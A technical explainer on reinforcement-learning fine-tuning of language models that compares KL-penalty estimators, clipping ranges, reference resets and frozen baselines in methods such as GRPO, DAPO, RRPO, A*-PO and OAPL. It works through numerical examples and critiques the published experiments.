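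Çağatan and colleagues trained 80 models on mathematical problems to compare the two objectives. Clipped GRPO became unstable at about eight passes over each batch and collapsed by 16 passes in most configurations. The quadratic version broke down at 16 passes for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters but stayed stable for the 3-billion-parameter one. Both methods did about equally well on MATH500, a set of competition problems. On the easier GSM8K problems, the quadratic version did worse for two of the three model sizes, apparently because it produced more answers that were incomplete or in the wrong language.

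They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model of human preferences, with and without a KL penalty. The comparison used RLOO advantages throughout. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and the last column averages six tests of general ability:

| Training | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Clipping and KL penalty | 47.0% | 53.1% |
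| Clipping only | 44.1% | 50.5% |
| Quadratic cost and KL penalty | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Quadratic cost only | 54.2% | 57.2% |

Replacing the clip with a quadratic penalty preserved more of the starting model's ability than adding the KL penalty did. Once the clip was replaced, the KL penalty made little further difference. Limiting each step can evidently matter more than limiting total drift, at least at the software's default KL penalty strength. But the reward also rose more slowly with the quadratic penalty, so part of the benefit may come from training less aggressively.

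### Four ways to estimate the same penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so engineers estimate it from the answers that the model samples. With $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the two common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both average to the KL divergence, because $u$ averages to 1 over the policy's own samples. $K_3$ is never negative and usually varies less. For example, if a policy moves from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $K_1$ ranges from −1.10 to 1.10 and $K_3$ from 0.16 to 0.90. Both average 0.40.

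An estimator of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each answer and which answers the model samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that each of the two usual ways to apply the estimate accounts for only one of these effects. Subtracting it from the reward captures the change in sampling, while adding it to the loss, as GRPO does, captures the change in the estimates.

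Applied to the three-answer example, the four combinations push the raw scores by the amounts below, before multiplication by $\beta$. The last column gives the result of Shah and colleagues' experiments on language models:

| Estimator and placement | A | B | C | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | −0.42 | +0.27 | +0.15 | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
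| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.02 | +0.07 | −0.05 | Collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 | Stable |

Only $K_1$ in the reward gives the true gradient of the KL divergence. $K_1$ in the loss adds noise but has no effect on average, for the same reason that a baseline cancels. An engineer who uses it may believe that a penalty is keeping the model close to the reference policy when there is no such penalty.

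Putting $K_3$ in the reward can push the policy further from the reference. C's probability has already fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, and the penalty lowers it further. Putting $K_3$ in the loss also gives a biased gradient, but it pulls every answer's probability back towards the reference. This gradient equals the imitation term from the previous section, as if the model were training on the reference policy's outputs.

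Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical problems, with four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Putting $K_3$ in the reward made training collapse partially or completely at every value. Of the two stable versions, $K_1$ in the reward did better. For the Qwen model with $\beta$ at 0.05, its relative advantage averaged about 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions. For the Llama model, the advantage was larger in mathematics. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher scores with both stable versions.

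Studies of "the KL penalty" may therefore be testing different things. A poor result could come from the estimator rather than from anchoring itself.

### Low drift can hide lost answers

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty could rescue a run whose test score had started to fall. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without a penalty. Its score on separate test problems peaked and then fell, while its training reward kept rising. They restarted from the peak, using the model at that point as the reference. The penalty only delayed the decline when $\beta$ was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and when $\beta$ was 1 the model remained stable but stopped improving.

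Their explanation depends on the direction in which the KL divergence is measured. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over the trained policy's answers, while the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference's. Suppose the reference splits its probability equally between two good solutions and the trained policy gives one of them 99%. The reverse KL is then 0.64, and it cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 even if the other solution's probability falls to zero. The forward KL is 1.61 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

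In the experiments, a larger $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The model had stayed close to the reference as measured by reverse KL, the usual measure, but had lost many of the reference's ways of solving problems.

Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reverse KL's tolerance for dropped answers. That explanation doesn't quite fit their main experiments, which used $K_3$ in the loss, because Shah and colleagues show that this setting follows the gradient of a *forward* KL at each token. A simpler explanation may be that the penalty applies only to text the current policy generates. Once the policy no longer begins a certain kind of solution, there are no samples through which the penalty could restore it. An estimator with the correct gradient gave the same pattern, so gradient bias is probably not the cause.

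Their remedy brings the missing samples back. For each problem, the algorithm adds one correct answer from the reference policy to the group that the current policy generated. It also calculates the clipped ratio for a mixture of the two policies:

$$\rho_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\alpha\pi_{\mathrm{old}} + (1-\alpha)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The mixture lets tokens that are more likely under the reference than under the old policy rise further before clipping takes effect. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.1 under the reference can rise to 0.017 instead of 0.012. There is no separate KL penalty.

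After 200 more steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 45.6% to 54.3%. The researchers chose the checkpoints by their score on one of the three tests, which biases the averages upward, but both models also improved on the other two. When combined with a different RL algorithm, the method raised mathematics performance by only 1.7 points and lowered scores on two general tests by one to two points each.

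The answers added from the reference policy kept training stable. When Huang, Wu and colleagues left them out but kept the mixed ratio, training eventually collapsed. With the answers and an ordinary ratio, training was stable but peaked lower. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that a KL penalty did not consistently prevent collapse, while replay, which trains the model again on earlier successes, kept training stable. Captioning researchers saw a similar result when they mixed human captions back into RL training.

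### Should reasoning training keep the penalty?

The KL penalty became standard when rewards came from models of human preferences, which are unreliable on outputs unlike their training data. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the reward, so many researchers see less reason to keep the model close to its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

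DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Plain GRPO had reached 30%. The paper reports the improvement step by step:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
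| Weight every token equally | 42% |
| Skip problems where all answers are right or all are wrong | 50% |

The result shows that a strong recipe can work without the KL penalty, but not that removing the penalty helped, because removal is not one of the steps.

Experiments besides those of Shah and colleagues support a weak penalty or none, at least with fresh samples. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found that smaller values of $\beta$ made small models more accurate and more stable on MATH500. But their reference was a sharpened version of the starting model, so the result may not apply to an ordinary KL penalty. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) also objects that the penalty's gradient can oppose the reward's even when the model is reasoning correctly.

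The case for keeping an anchor is stronger when the samples are old. Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, on answers from policies up to 20 updates behind. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a very small one ($\beta = 0.005$) stabilised it with either of the two sound estimators. This fits the theory in the previous section, where no baseline could make the best policy a resting point if the old samples were uncorrected and there was no penalty.

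In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and programming, and observed failures both with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint. Under the fixed penalty, the drift and the reward levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the drift rose sharply.

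Their alternative prompts the original model to correct each new answer with as few changes as possible. If the correction scores higher, the policy also trains to reproduce it. The original model returns sound answers unchanged, which puts almost no pull on the policy, so the policy can drift far as long as its answers remain coherent. Adding the method to DAPO raised a small coding model's average score on four tests by a relative 31%.

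The penalty may also be useful even if it barely limits drift. With rewards of 0 or 1, every policy that gives only correct answers is equally good. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a very small KL penalty selects one of these policies, the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one with 0.6. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal probabilities of the correct answers approach 0.75 and 0.25, which preserves their ratio of three to one. Without the penalty, the more common answer's raw score at first rises three times as fast, and the less common one falls further behind. A small penalty may therefore help preserve variety, but only if training gets close to the optimum.

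### Loosening the upper clip

DAPO's treatment of clipping has been easier to test than its removal of the penalty. DAPO argues that a symmetric clipping range restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, so clipping never stops its probability from rising. Clipping therefore tends to preserve whatever the model already prefers. In the DAPO experiments, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

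DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, because a looser lower limit would let training push the probability of rare tokens to zero. The effect of the higher limit compounds over rounds. If a token's probability grows as much as clipping allows in every round, it takes 22 rounds to rise from 1% to 50% with a limit of 1.2, and 16 with a limit of 1.28. After the change, the model's outputs stayed more varied during training, and its AIME score rose by two points.

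A tighter clipping limit can concentrate larger changes in fewer tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two models trained with upper limits of 1.2 and 1.28. The model trained at 1.2 had a smaller share of tokens with a noticeably different distribution from the starting model's, but the distributions at those tokens had changed more.

### Moving the reference

Engineers can also keep a reference but periodically replace it with the current policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model, describes a run of 10,400 steps that replaced the reference every 400 steps. The KL penalty was also very weak ($\beta = 0.001$). Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but there was no comparison run with a fixed reference.

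The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains why a similar method, ProRL, updates its reference policy. After a few hundred steps, the accumulated KL divergence from a fixed reference can dominate the objective and stall learning. ProRL therefore replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser, but keeps the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the same remedy for long runs in which scores on programming problems suddenly fell, or progress stopped while the KL divergence jumped.

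Resets remove the limit on total drift. If training reached the optimum before every reset, each round would multiply the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $t$ rounds, the policy would be proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a penalty only $1/t$ as strong. In the three-answer example with $\beta$ at 0.5, the drift from the original policy is 0.20 after one round, 0.58 after two and 1.39 after five. The fifth-round policy is the one that a single round with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would produce. A penalty with resets is therefore conservative in Kakade and Langford's sense, because it limits the change in each round but not the total.

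Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the path to the final policy matters, which could be a reason to use resets even if a weaker penalty leads to the same policy. Ordinary policy gradients can make the best answer less likely even as the average reward rises. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. One exact gradient step with a step size of 1 raises the mean reward from 0.77 to 0.79 but lowers A's probability from 0.050 to 0.047. B starts out so much more likely than A that its probability rises at the expense of both A and C.

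This effect is called coverage collapse, and it can provably be severe. In the proof's worst case, the starting model needs at most about six attempts on average to produce the best answer. Training then makes that answer exponentially rare before it recovers, so the number of training steps needed also grows exponentially as the required accuracy increases. A fixed KL penalty does not help, because it must be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best answer has become rare.

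With resets, the penalty can be strong, because each round needs only a small improvement. A policy that stays close to the optimum of each round keeps the best answer available. If every round were exact, the shortfall in reward after $t$ rounds would be at most

$$\frac{\beta \log C}{t},$$

where $C$ is the average number of attempts that the starting model needs to produce a best answer. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, 36 rounds would bring the policy within 0.05 of the maximum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues extend the guarantee to simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with approximate rounds, though only for models that train a final layer on fixed features. In their analysis, the KL penalty keeps each round's optimisation manageable. Clipping mainly reduces the noise from very large probability ratios.

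This theory supports a strong penalty with frequent resets. DeepSeek-R1 used a very weak penalty with infrequent resets, so its success is not good evidence for the theory. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested the theory more directly by comparing three ways of relaxing the anchor for models trained on human preferences. Resets worked better than a penalty that was weaker from the start. They also worked better than a fixed reference with a penalty of $\beta/i$ in round $i$, even though both methods would have the same optimum in every round if training converged. Huang, Wu and colleagues likewise found that replacing the reference every 80 to 160 steps gave better results than never replacing it.

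Results depend on the quality of each new reference. When Huang, Wu and colleagues started their method from a model whose scores had already declined, the scores recovered but stayed below those of a run started from the peak. A reset on a fixed schedule makes the current policy the new anchor whether or not it has improved. Routing researchers replace their baseline policy only when the new one is significantly better in a statistical test, but none of these language-model recipes includes a comparable check.

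### What current recipes do

Recent recipes still differ on whether to use a KL penalty:

| Recipe | Clipping range for the ratio | KL penalty ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first RL stage (2025) | Up to 11, no lower limit | 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps |
| DAPO (2025) | 0.8 to 1.28 | None |
| *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026) | 0.8 to 1.28 | None |
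| *Mind the Domain Gap* (November 2026) | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.01 |

*DeepSeek-R1* sets $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a token can become 11 times as probable before clipping applies, and clipping never applies to a decrease. The paper warns that a lower value can remove the gradients of many tokens and a higher one can destabilise training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) follows DAPO's settings exactly. In October 2026, *Copying Is Not Grounding* still used GRPO's default KL coefficient of 0.04 for its KL comparison.

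Several recipes thus share an asymmetric clipping range of roughly 0.8 to 1.3, but they differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues see little consensus among leading open models even on which objective to optimise. Engineers who keep the penalty usually make it so weak that the optimal policy could drift very far. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) treats a $\beta$ of 1 as a stress test, but even that would let an answer become 2.7 times as probable as before.

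## What happens when baseline, KL penalty and clipping all refer to one frozen policy?

In GRPO, the baseline, the clipping range and the KL penalty can each refer to a different policy. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen et al., 2026) describes ReRanking Preference Optimization (RRPO), a method that takes all three from a single frozen model.

RRPO trains a reranker, one component of a system that answers questions from a document collection. A search engine finds 100 candidate passages, the reranker scores each one, and a language model (the reader) answers from the highest-scoring passages. Rerankers usually learn from human judgements of relevance, but a relevant passage isn't always useful. If the question is who discovered penicillin, for example, a short timeline entry may help the reader more than a long historical article. RRPO therefore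 rewards the reranker for the quality of the reader's answer.

### The training loop

The policy is a small reranker, usually with about 300 million parameters, and the reference is a frozen copy from before RL. For each training question, the algorithm does the following:

1. The reranker turns its scores into probabilities and samples $k$ passages one at a time, without repeats. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, $k$ is 3. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions reworded to have one clear answer, it is 5.
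2. After each pick, the reader answers from the passages picked so far. The reward $r_t$ adds exact match (1 or 0), F1 (word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) and a hit term (1 if the correct answer appears in the response, −1 if not). A perfect answer earns 3 and a completely wrong one −1.
3. The reader also answers from the frozen reranker's top $t$ passages. The reward for that answer is the baseline $b_t$.
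4. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a standard part of PPO, combines the rewards and baselines into an advantage for each pick.
5. The algorithm subtracts the mean of recent advantages and divides by their standard deviation.
6. The reranker's parameters move up the gradient of a clipped objective with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, minus a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$.

Wu and colleagues chose a frozen baseline because a learned critic worked badly. The rewards jump between a few values, while a neural network tends to predict smooth ones. A frozen baseline also needs computing only once per question, because the frozen reranker always picks the same passages and the reader's answers involve no randomness. Late in training, reusing the reader's stored answers avoided nearly half of the calls to the reader.

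The KL penalty uses the $K_3$ estimator in the loss, one of the two versions that Shah and colleagues found stable. At this strength, the penalty allows a lot of drift. If it were the only restraint, the policy in the three-answer example would move from probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03.

### What RRPO achieved

RRPO improved all four rerankers that Wu and colleagues tried. The table shows F1 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader:

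| Reranker | HotpotQA, before RL | HotpotQA, after RL | AmbigNQ, before RL | AmbigNQ, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte | 41.23 | 43.22 | 48.55 | 49.67 |
| jina | 40.65 | 42.16 | 45.53 | 46.20 |
| bge | 40.46 | 40.76 | 45.01 | 45.87 |
| Qwen3 | 25.71 | 27.73 | 42.87 | 45.17 |
| None (search engine's order) | 35.42 | – | 32.18 | – |

Repeated runs with the gte reranker averaged 43.09 and 49.59, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.15, so chance differences between runs can't explain its gains. The Qwen3 row shows that a reranker can beat the frozen policy and still be worse than no reranker. On HotpotQA before RL, the reader's answers were much worse with the Qwen3 reranker than with the search engine's own order. RL raised the score by two points, but it remained almost eight points below the score without a reranker.

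The paper states that the reader received three passages for HotpotQA and five for AmbigNQ in these tests, but a later comparison lists the same AmbigNQ scores for the gte reranker as results with one passage. With three passages, that reranker's F1 rose from 45.06 to 46.38 on HotpotQA and from 51.36 to 52.18 on AmbigNQ. RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter reranker, reached 44.49 and 51.58.

The reranker seems to help readers other than the one it was trained with. After training with a 3-billion-parameter reader, it raised the HotpotQA score of a 14-billion-parameter reader from 44.62 to 45.99. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reader raised that score to 46.37. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was not used in training, exact match with three passages fell slightly, from 26.46 to 26.36, while F1 rose from 31.36 to 31.47. With five passages, both measures improved.

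None of this shows how much the frozen baseline contributed. The only ablation varies the number of passages per question during training. In a separate comparison on AmbigNQ, PPO with a learned critic reached an F1 of 48.97, against 49.67 for RRPO and 48.55 before RL. But a critic can predict different values depending on which passages remain, so replacing it also changes how the algorithm assigns credit to each pick. Isolating the effect of anchoring would require running RRPO with another simple baseline, such as the current policy's greedy reward or the average reward of several samples.

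### Does the baseline steer the reranker past the reference?

Wu and colleagues argue that the frozen baseline, together with the ratio and the KL penalty, guides updates "towards outperforming" the reference and reduces the risk of serious degradation. To test the baseline's part in this, we need to see what GAE does with it. The formulas are

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,b_{t+1} - b_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{j=t}^{k} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\delta_j,$$

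with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and a baseline of zero after the last pick. (The published sum stops at $k-1$, which would leave out the reward for the complete set of passages. This is presumably an indexing slip.)

In ordinary GAE, the value of the next state depends on the action just taken, so it tells the algorithm something about that action. In RRPO, $b_{t+1}$ is the same whichever passage the reranker picked. Collecting the baselines into one term gives

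$$A_t = \sum_{j=t}^{k} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,r_j - c_t, \qquad c_t = b_t - \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=t+1}^{k}(\gamma\lambda)^{j-t-1}\,b_j.$$

Since $c_t$ depends only on the question and the step, it cancels out of an ordinary policy gradient, like any other valid baseline. GAE changes the average update only by discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 per step. The 
average update therefore doesn't depend on how good the frozen reranker is.

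Even for a single sample, the advantage doesn't measure improvement over the reference. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the sampled passages lead to the same rewards as the reference's at every step. If both succeed throughout, with rewards of 3, the first pick has an advantage of 5.76. If both fail throughout, with rewards of −1, its advantage is −1.92. If the reference fails throughout but the reranker's third passage lets the reader answer perfectly, the first pick's advantage is 1.62. The first pick therefore gets a much larger advantage for tying with the reference on an easy question than for beating it on a hard one.

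This happens because GAE expects $V$ to be the sum of all future rewards, while RRPO uses the reward at one step. An engineer could fix the problem by setting

$$V(s_t) = \sum_{j=t}^{k}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,b_j,$$

which makes $\delta_t$ equal to $r_t - b_t$. The advantage would then be the discounted sum of improvements over the reference, and every tie would score zero. The average update would stay the same, but with less noise, at least while the policy is still close to the reference.

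Normalisation also changes the baseline by subtracting the average raw advantage, which rises as the reranker improves. The baseline's overall level therefore follows the current policy, and only the differences between questions remain tied to the frozen one. This partly corrects for the stale baseline, which could otherwise make the policy commit too early.

### When the reference is also in the ratio

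The baseline cancels only if the rest of the update is an ordinary policy gradient. In PPO and GRPO, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* shows, the ratio compares the current policy with the old policy that generated the samples. RRPO's published objective instead uses

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)},$$

although the samples come from the current policy. Dividing by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would be the right correction if the *reference* had generated the samples. With samples from the current policy, it gives extra weight to passages that have already become more probable.

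The baseline then affects the average update. If $b$ is the total amount subtracted from the reward, its contribution before clipping is

$$\begin{aligned}
-b\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\rho\big] &= -b\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} \\
&= -\frac{b}{2}\,\nabla\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} \\
&= -\frac{b}{2}\,\nabla\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).
\end{aligned}$$

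The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the sum in the second line minus one. Like the KL divergence, it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. A positive baseline therefore pulls the policy towards the reference, and a negative one pushes it away. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so the baseline has no effect on average.

In the three-answer example, suppose the policy has moved from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average updates to the raw scores are then:

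| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.25 | −0.89 | −0.36 |
| 0 | +0.66 | −0.46 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | +0.30 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| 1 | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Any, with an ordinary policy gradient | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

With a baseline above about 1.1, the policy would move back towards the reference even though A is the best answer. A baseline of 0.6, the reward of the reference's greedy answer, lowers A's score by 0.36, while RRPO's KL penalty lowers it by only 0.04. So if the experiments used the published ratio, the baseline could have been a much stronger anchor than the KL penalty.

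The direction of the pull would depend on the question. At the last pick, the raw baseline is 3 if the reference led to a perfect answer and −1 if it led to a completely wrong one. The reranker would be pulled towards the reference where the reference succeeded and pushed away where it failed, which is close to how Wu and colleagues describe the baseline's effect. But normalisation can change the sign. If the average recent advantage is 1.2, subtracting it from each advantage raises an effective baseline of −1 to +0.2, and the push away from the reference becomes a weak pull towards it.

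Clipping would then also work differently. With the baseline at 0.6, the policy in the example gets no gradient from the clipped objective. A has a positive advantage, but its ratio of 3 is above the upper limit of 1.2. C has a negative advantage, and its ratio of 0.33 is below the lower limit of 0.8. B's advantage is zero. The only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the frozen policy.

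The clipping range would also stay fixed for the whole run. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the reranker could move one passage above another only if the reference had made the higher-ranked one less than 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times as probable. However, clipping doesn't strictly keep ratios inside the range.

The experiments may not have worked this way. RRPO's pseudocode also stores the probabilities under the policy that generated the samples, which the published ratio doesn't use. If the code divides by those stored probabilities, the method is ordinary PPO with an unusual baseline. The baseline then cancels before clipping, and the clipping range moves with every batch. It's worth checking which ratio the released code uses before building on RRPO or citing it as evidence for anchoring.

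### Estimating the best achievable value from the reference

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, also compute the baseline from a frozen reference, but they don't use the reference's own score. Their method, A\*-PO, estimates how well the *best* policy would do under a KL penalty:

$$V^* = \beta\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

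This is the optimal soft value from Cao and colleagues' analysis. At the optimum, every answer has this same reward after the KL penalty is subtracted. The expectation in it is taken over the reference policy's answers, so an engineer can estimate it before training.

Suppose the reference solves a problem 25% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. Correct answers contribute 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85 to the expectation and wrong ones 0.75, so $V^*$ is 0.5 × ln 2.60 ≈ 0.48. The estimate approaches the reference's average reward, 0.25, when $\beta$ is very large, and the best reward among the sampled answers when $\beta$ is very small.

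A\*-PO has two stages. In the first, the reference writes eight answers to each training problem, and the algorithm averages over them to get an estimate $\hat V^*$. In the second, the current policy writes one answer per problem, and training minimises

$$\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \big(r(y) - \hat V^*\big)\Big)^2.$$

If the estimate is exact, the loss is zero for every answer at the optimal policy. In the example, a correct answer should become $e^{0.52/0.5}$ ≈ 2.8 times as probable as under the reference, and a wrong answer 0.39 times as probable. This raises the success rate from 25% to 71%. The method has no critic, clipping or limit on the change from one update to the next, so the baseline and the restraint both come only from the frozen reference.

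The experiments don't match this description, because Brantley and colleagues used two values of $\beta$. They estimated $\hat V^*$ with $\beta_1 = 0.5$, for a smoother estimate, and trained with $\beta_2 = 0.001$, to let the policy pursue the reward more freely. With these values, the loss for a correct answer in the example would be zero only if that answer's probability rose by a factor of about $e^{520}$. Correct answers started with a quarter of the probability, so their total probability can at most quadruple.

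Training can still work because of what the gradient looks like. A step that reduces the loss moves the parameters in the direction

$$2\beta\,\Big(r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \hat V^*\Big)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y).$$

This is REINFORCE with a KL penalty in the reward and $\hat V^*$ as the baseline. While the samples are fresh, $\hat V^*$ cancels on average, so estimating it with the "wrong" $\beta$ adds noise but no bias. The expected update is then a policy gradient with a very weak KL penalty.

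### How A\*-PO compares with GRPO

Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen models on competition mathematics. With 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Training time | KL divergence from the reference | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 62.8% |
| PPO | 20.5 hours | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 hours | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL (learns from pairs of answers) | 14.7 hours | 0.124 | 74.6% |
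| A\*-PO | 11.0 hours | 0.078 | 76.2% |

A\*-PO had the highest accuracy and the least drift, and took about half as long to train as GRPO. The smaller models also drifted least with A\*-PO, but their accuracy on MATH500 was not the highest. With A\*-PO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 57.8%, compared with 58.0% with GRPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.2%, compared with 67.0% with REBEL.

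The low drift is weaker evidence for anchoring than it looks, because GRPO made twice as many updates as A\*-PO and its policy had more opportunities to move. GRPO also sampled only two answers per problem. When both are right or both are wrong, every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from that problem. A comparison with equal numbers of updates and larger groups would better test the anchor's effect.

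The advantage in accuracy also disappeared on long reasoning problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% on four mathematics competitions with A\*-PO, 21.5% with PPO and 21.0% with GRPO. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the model solved 55.0% with PPO and 50.8% with A\*-PO. A\*-PO was still faster, taking 49 hours compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO.

Brantley and colleagues compared the reference policy's average reward with other baselines by varying $\beta_1$ from infinity, where $\hat V^*$ equals that average, down to 1/8. Accuracy on MATH500 improved as $\beta_1$ fell. They expect even smaller values to do harm, because the baseline would then be a success rate that the model can't reach.

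A possible explanation for the improvement is that the baseline stays fixed while the policy gets better. Suppose the success rate on a problem rises from 25% to 75% during training. At the end, the average squared advantage is 0.44 if the baseline is the reference's average of 0.25, and 0.26 if the baseline is 0.48. At the start, the reference's average gives the lower value, 0.19 compared with 0.24, but the difference is much smaller. A frozen baseline therefore seems to work better when it is set above the reference's average to allow for later improvement.

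### Problems that the reference can't solve

A\*-PO can also use the reference policy's answers to filter the training problems, removing those for which all eight answers were wrong. The rationale is that RL rarely teaches a model to solve problems that the starting model never solves. This filtering cut the time for the second stage by 28% and gave the best MATH500 score in that set of experiments.

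However, the model may still be able to learn a problem when all eight of the reference's answers are wrong. If the reference succeeds 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%, so the filter would remove about two thirds of such problems, many of which the model might have learned to solve. Brantley and colleagues do not filter in their main results, to keep the comparison fair.

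The theoretical guarantee for A\*-PO also depends on the reference, because it assumes that the reference has at least some fixed chance of solving every problem. Under this and several other assumptions, A\*-PO provably approaches the performance of the best KL-penalised policy without any special method for exploring new answers. The part of the error bound that comes from estimating $V^*$ shrinks with the fourth root of the number of reference answers, so halving it takes 16 times as many. In practice, the benefit of more answers levelled off at about eight per problem.

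### Replacing the anchor in OAPL

OAPL, the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026), keeps the loss of A\*-PO but replaces the frozen reference with a recent copy of the policy. This copy generates the training answers, supplies the estimate of $V^*$ and anchors the KL penalty. After a set number of updates, OAPL overwrites the copy with the current policy and discards the old answers. It applies no penalty for moving away from the original model.

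Using one policy for all three purposes helps because the answers come from an older policy. It gives OAPL a KL penalty with the optimal soft value as the baseline, a combination that Cao and colleagues proved can work without probability ratios. An accurate baseline therefore matters more than in A\*-PO, where errors in the estimate cancel on average.

The estimate is biased slightly low. A problem with a 25% success rate has a true $V^*$ of 0.48 when $\beta$ is 0.5, but estimates from eight answers average about 0.44, because the logarithm lowers the estimate for unlucky groups more than it raises it for lucky ones. Because the samples are old, this low baseline makes training slightly more cautious within each round.

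In programming experiments, the copy of the policy that generated the answers was as many as 400 updates old. OAPL still matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, on the LiveCodeBench programming test while using about a third as many generated answers. On three mathematics competitions, it outperformed GRPO with probability ratios. The mathematics scores are each run's best accuracy, averaged over three runs, so a decline late in training wouldn't show in them. Ritter and colleagues also report that the policy's answers stayed varied, and that its chance of solving a problem improved for every number of attempts they tested, from 1 to 256.

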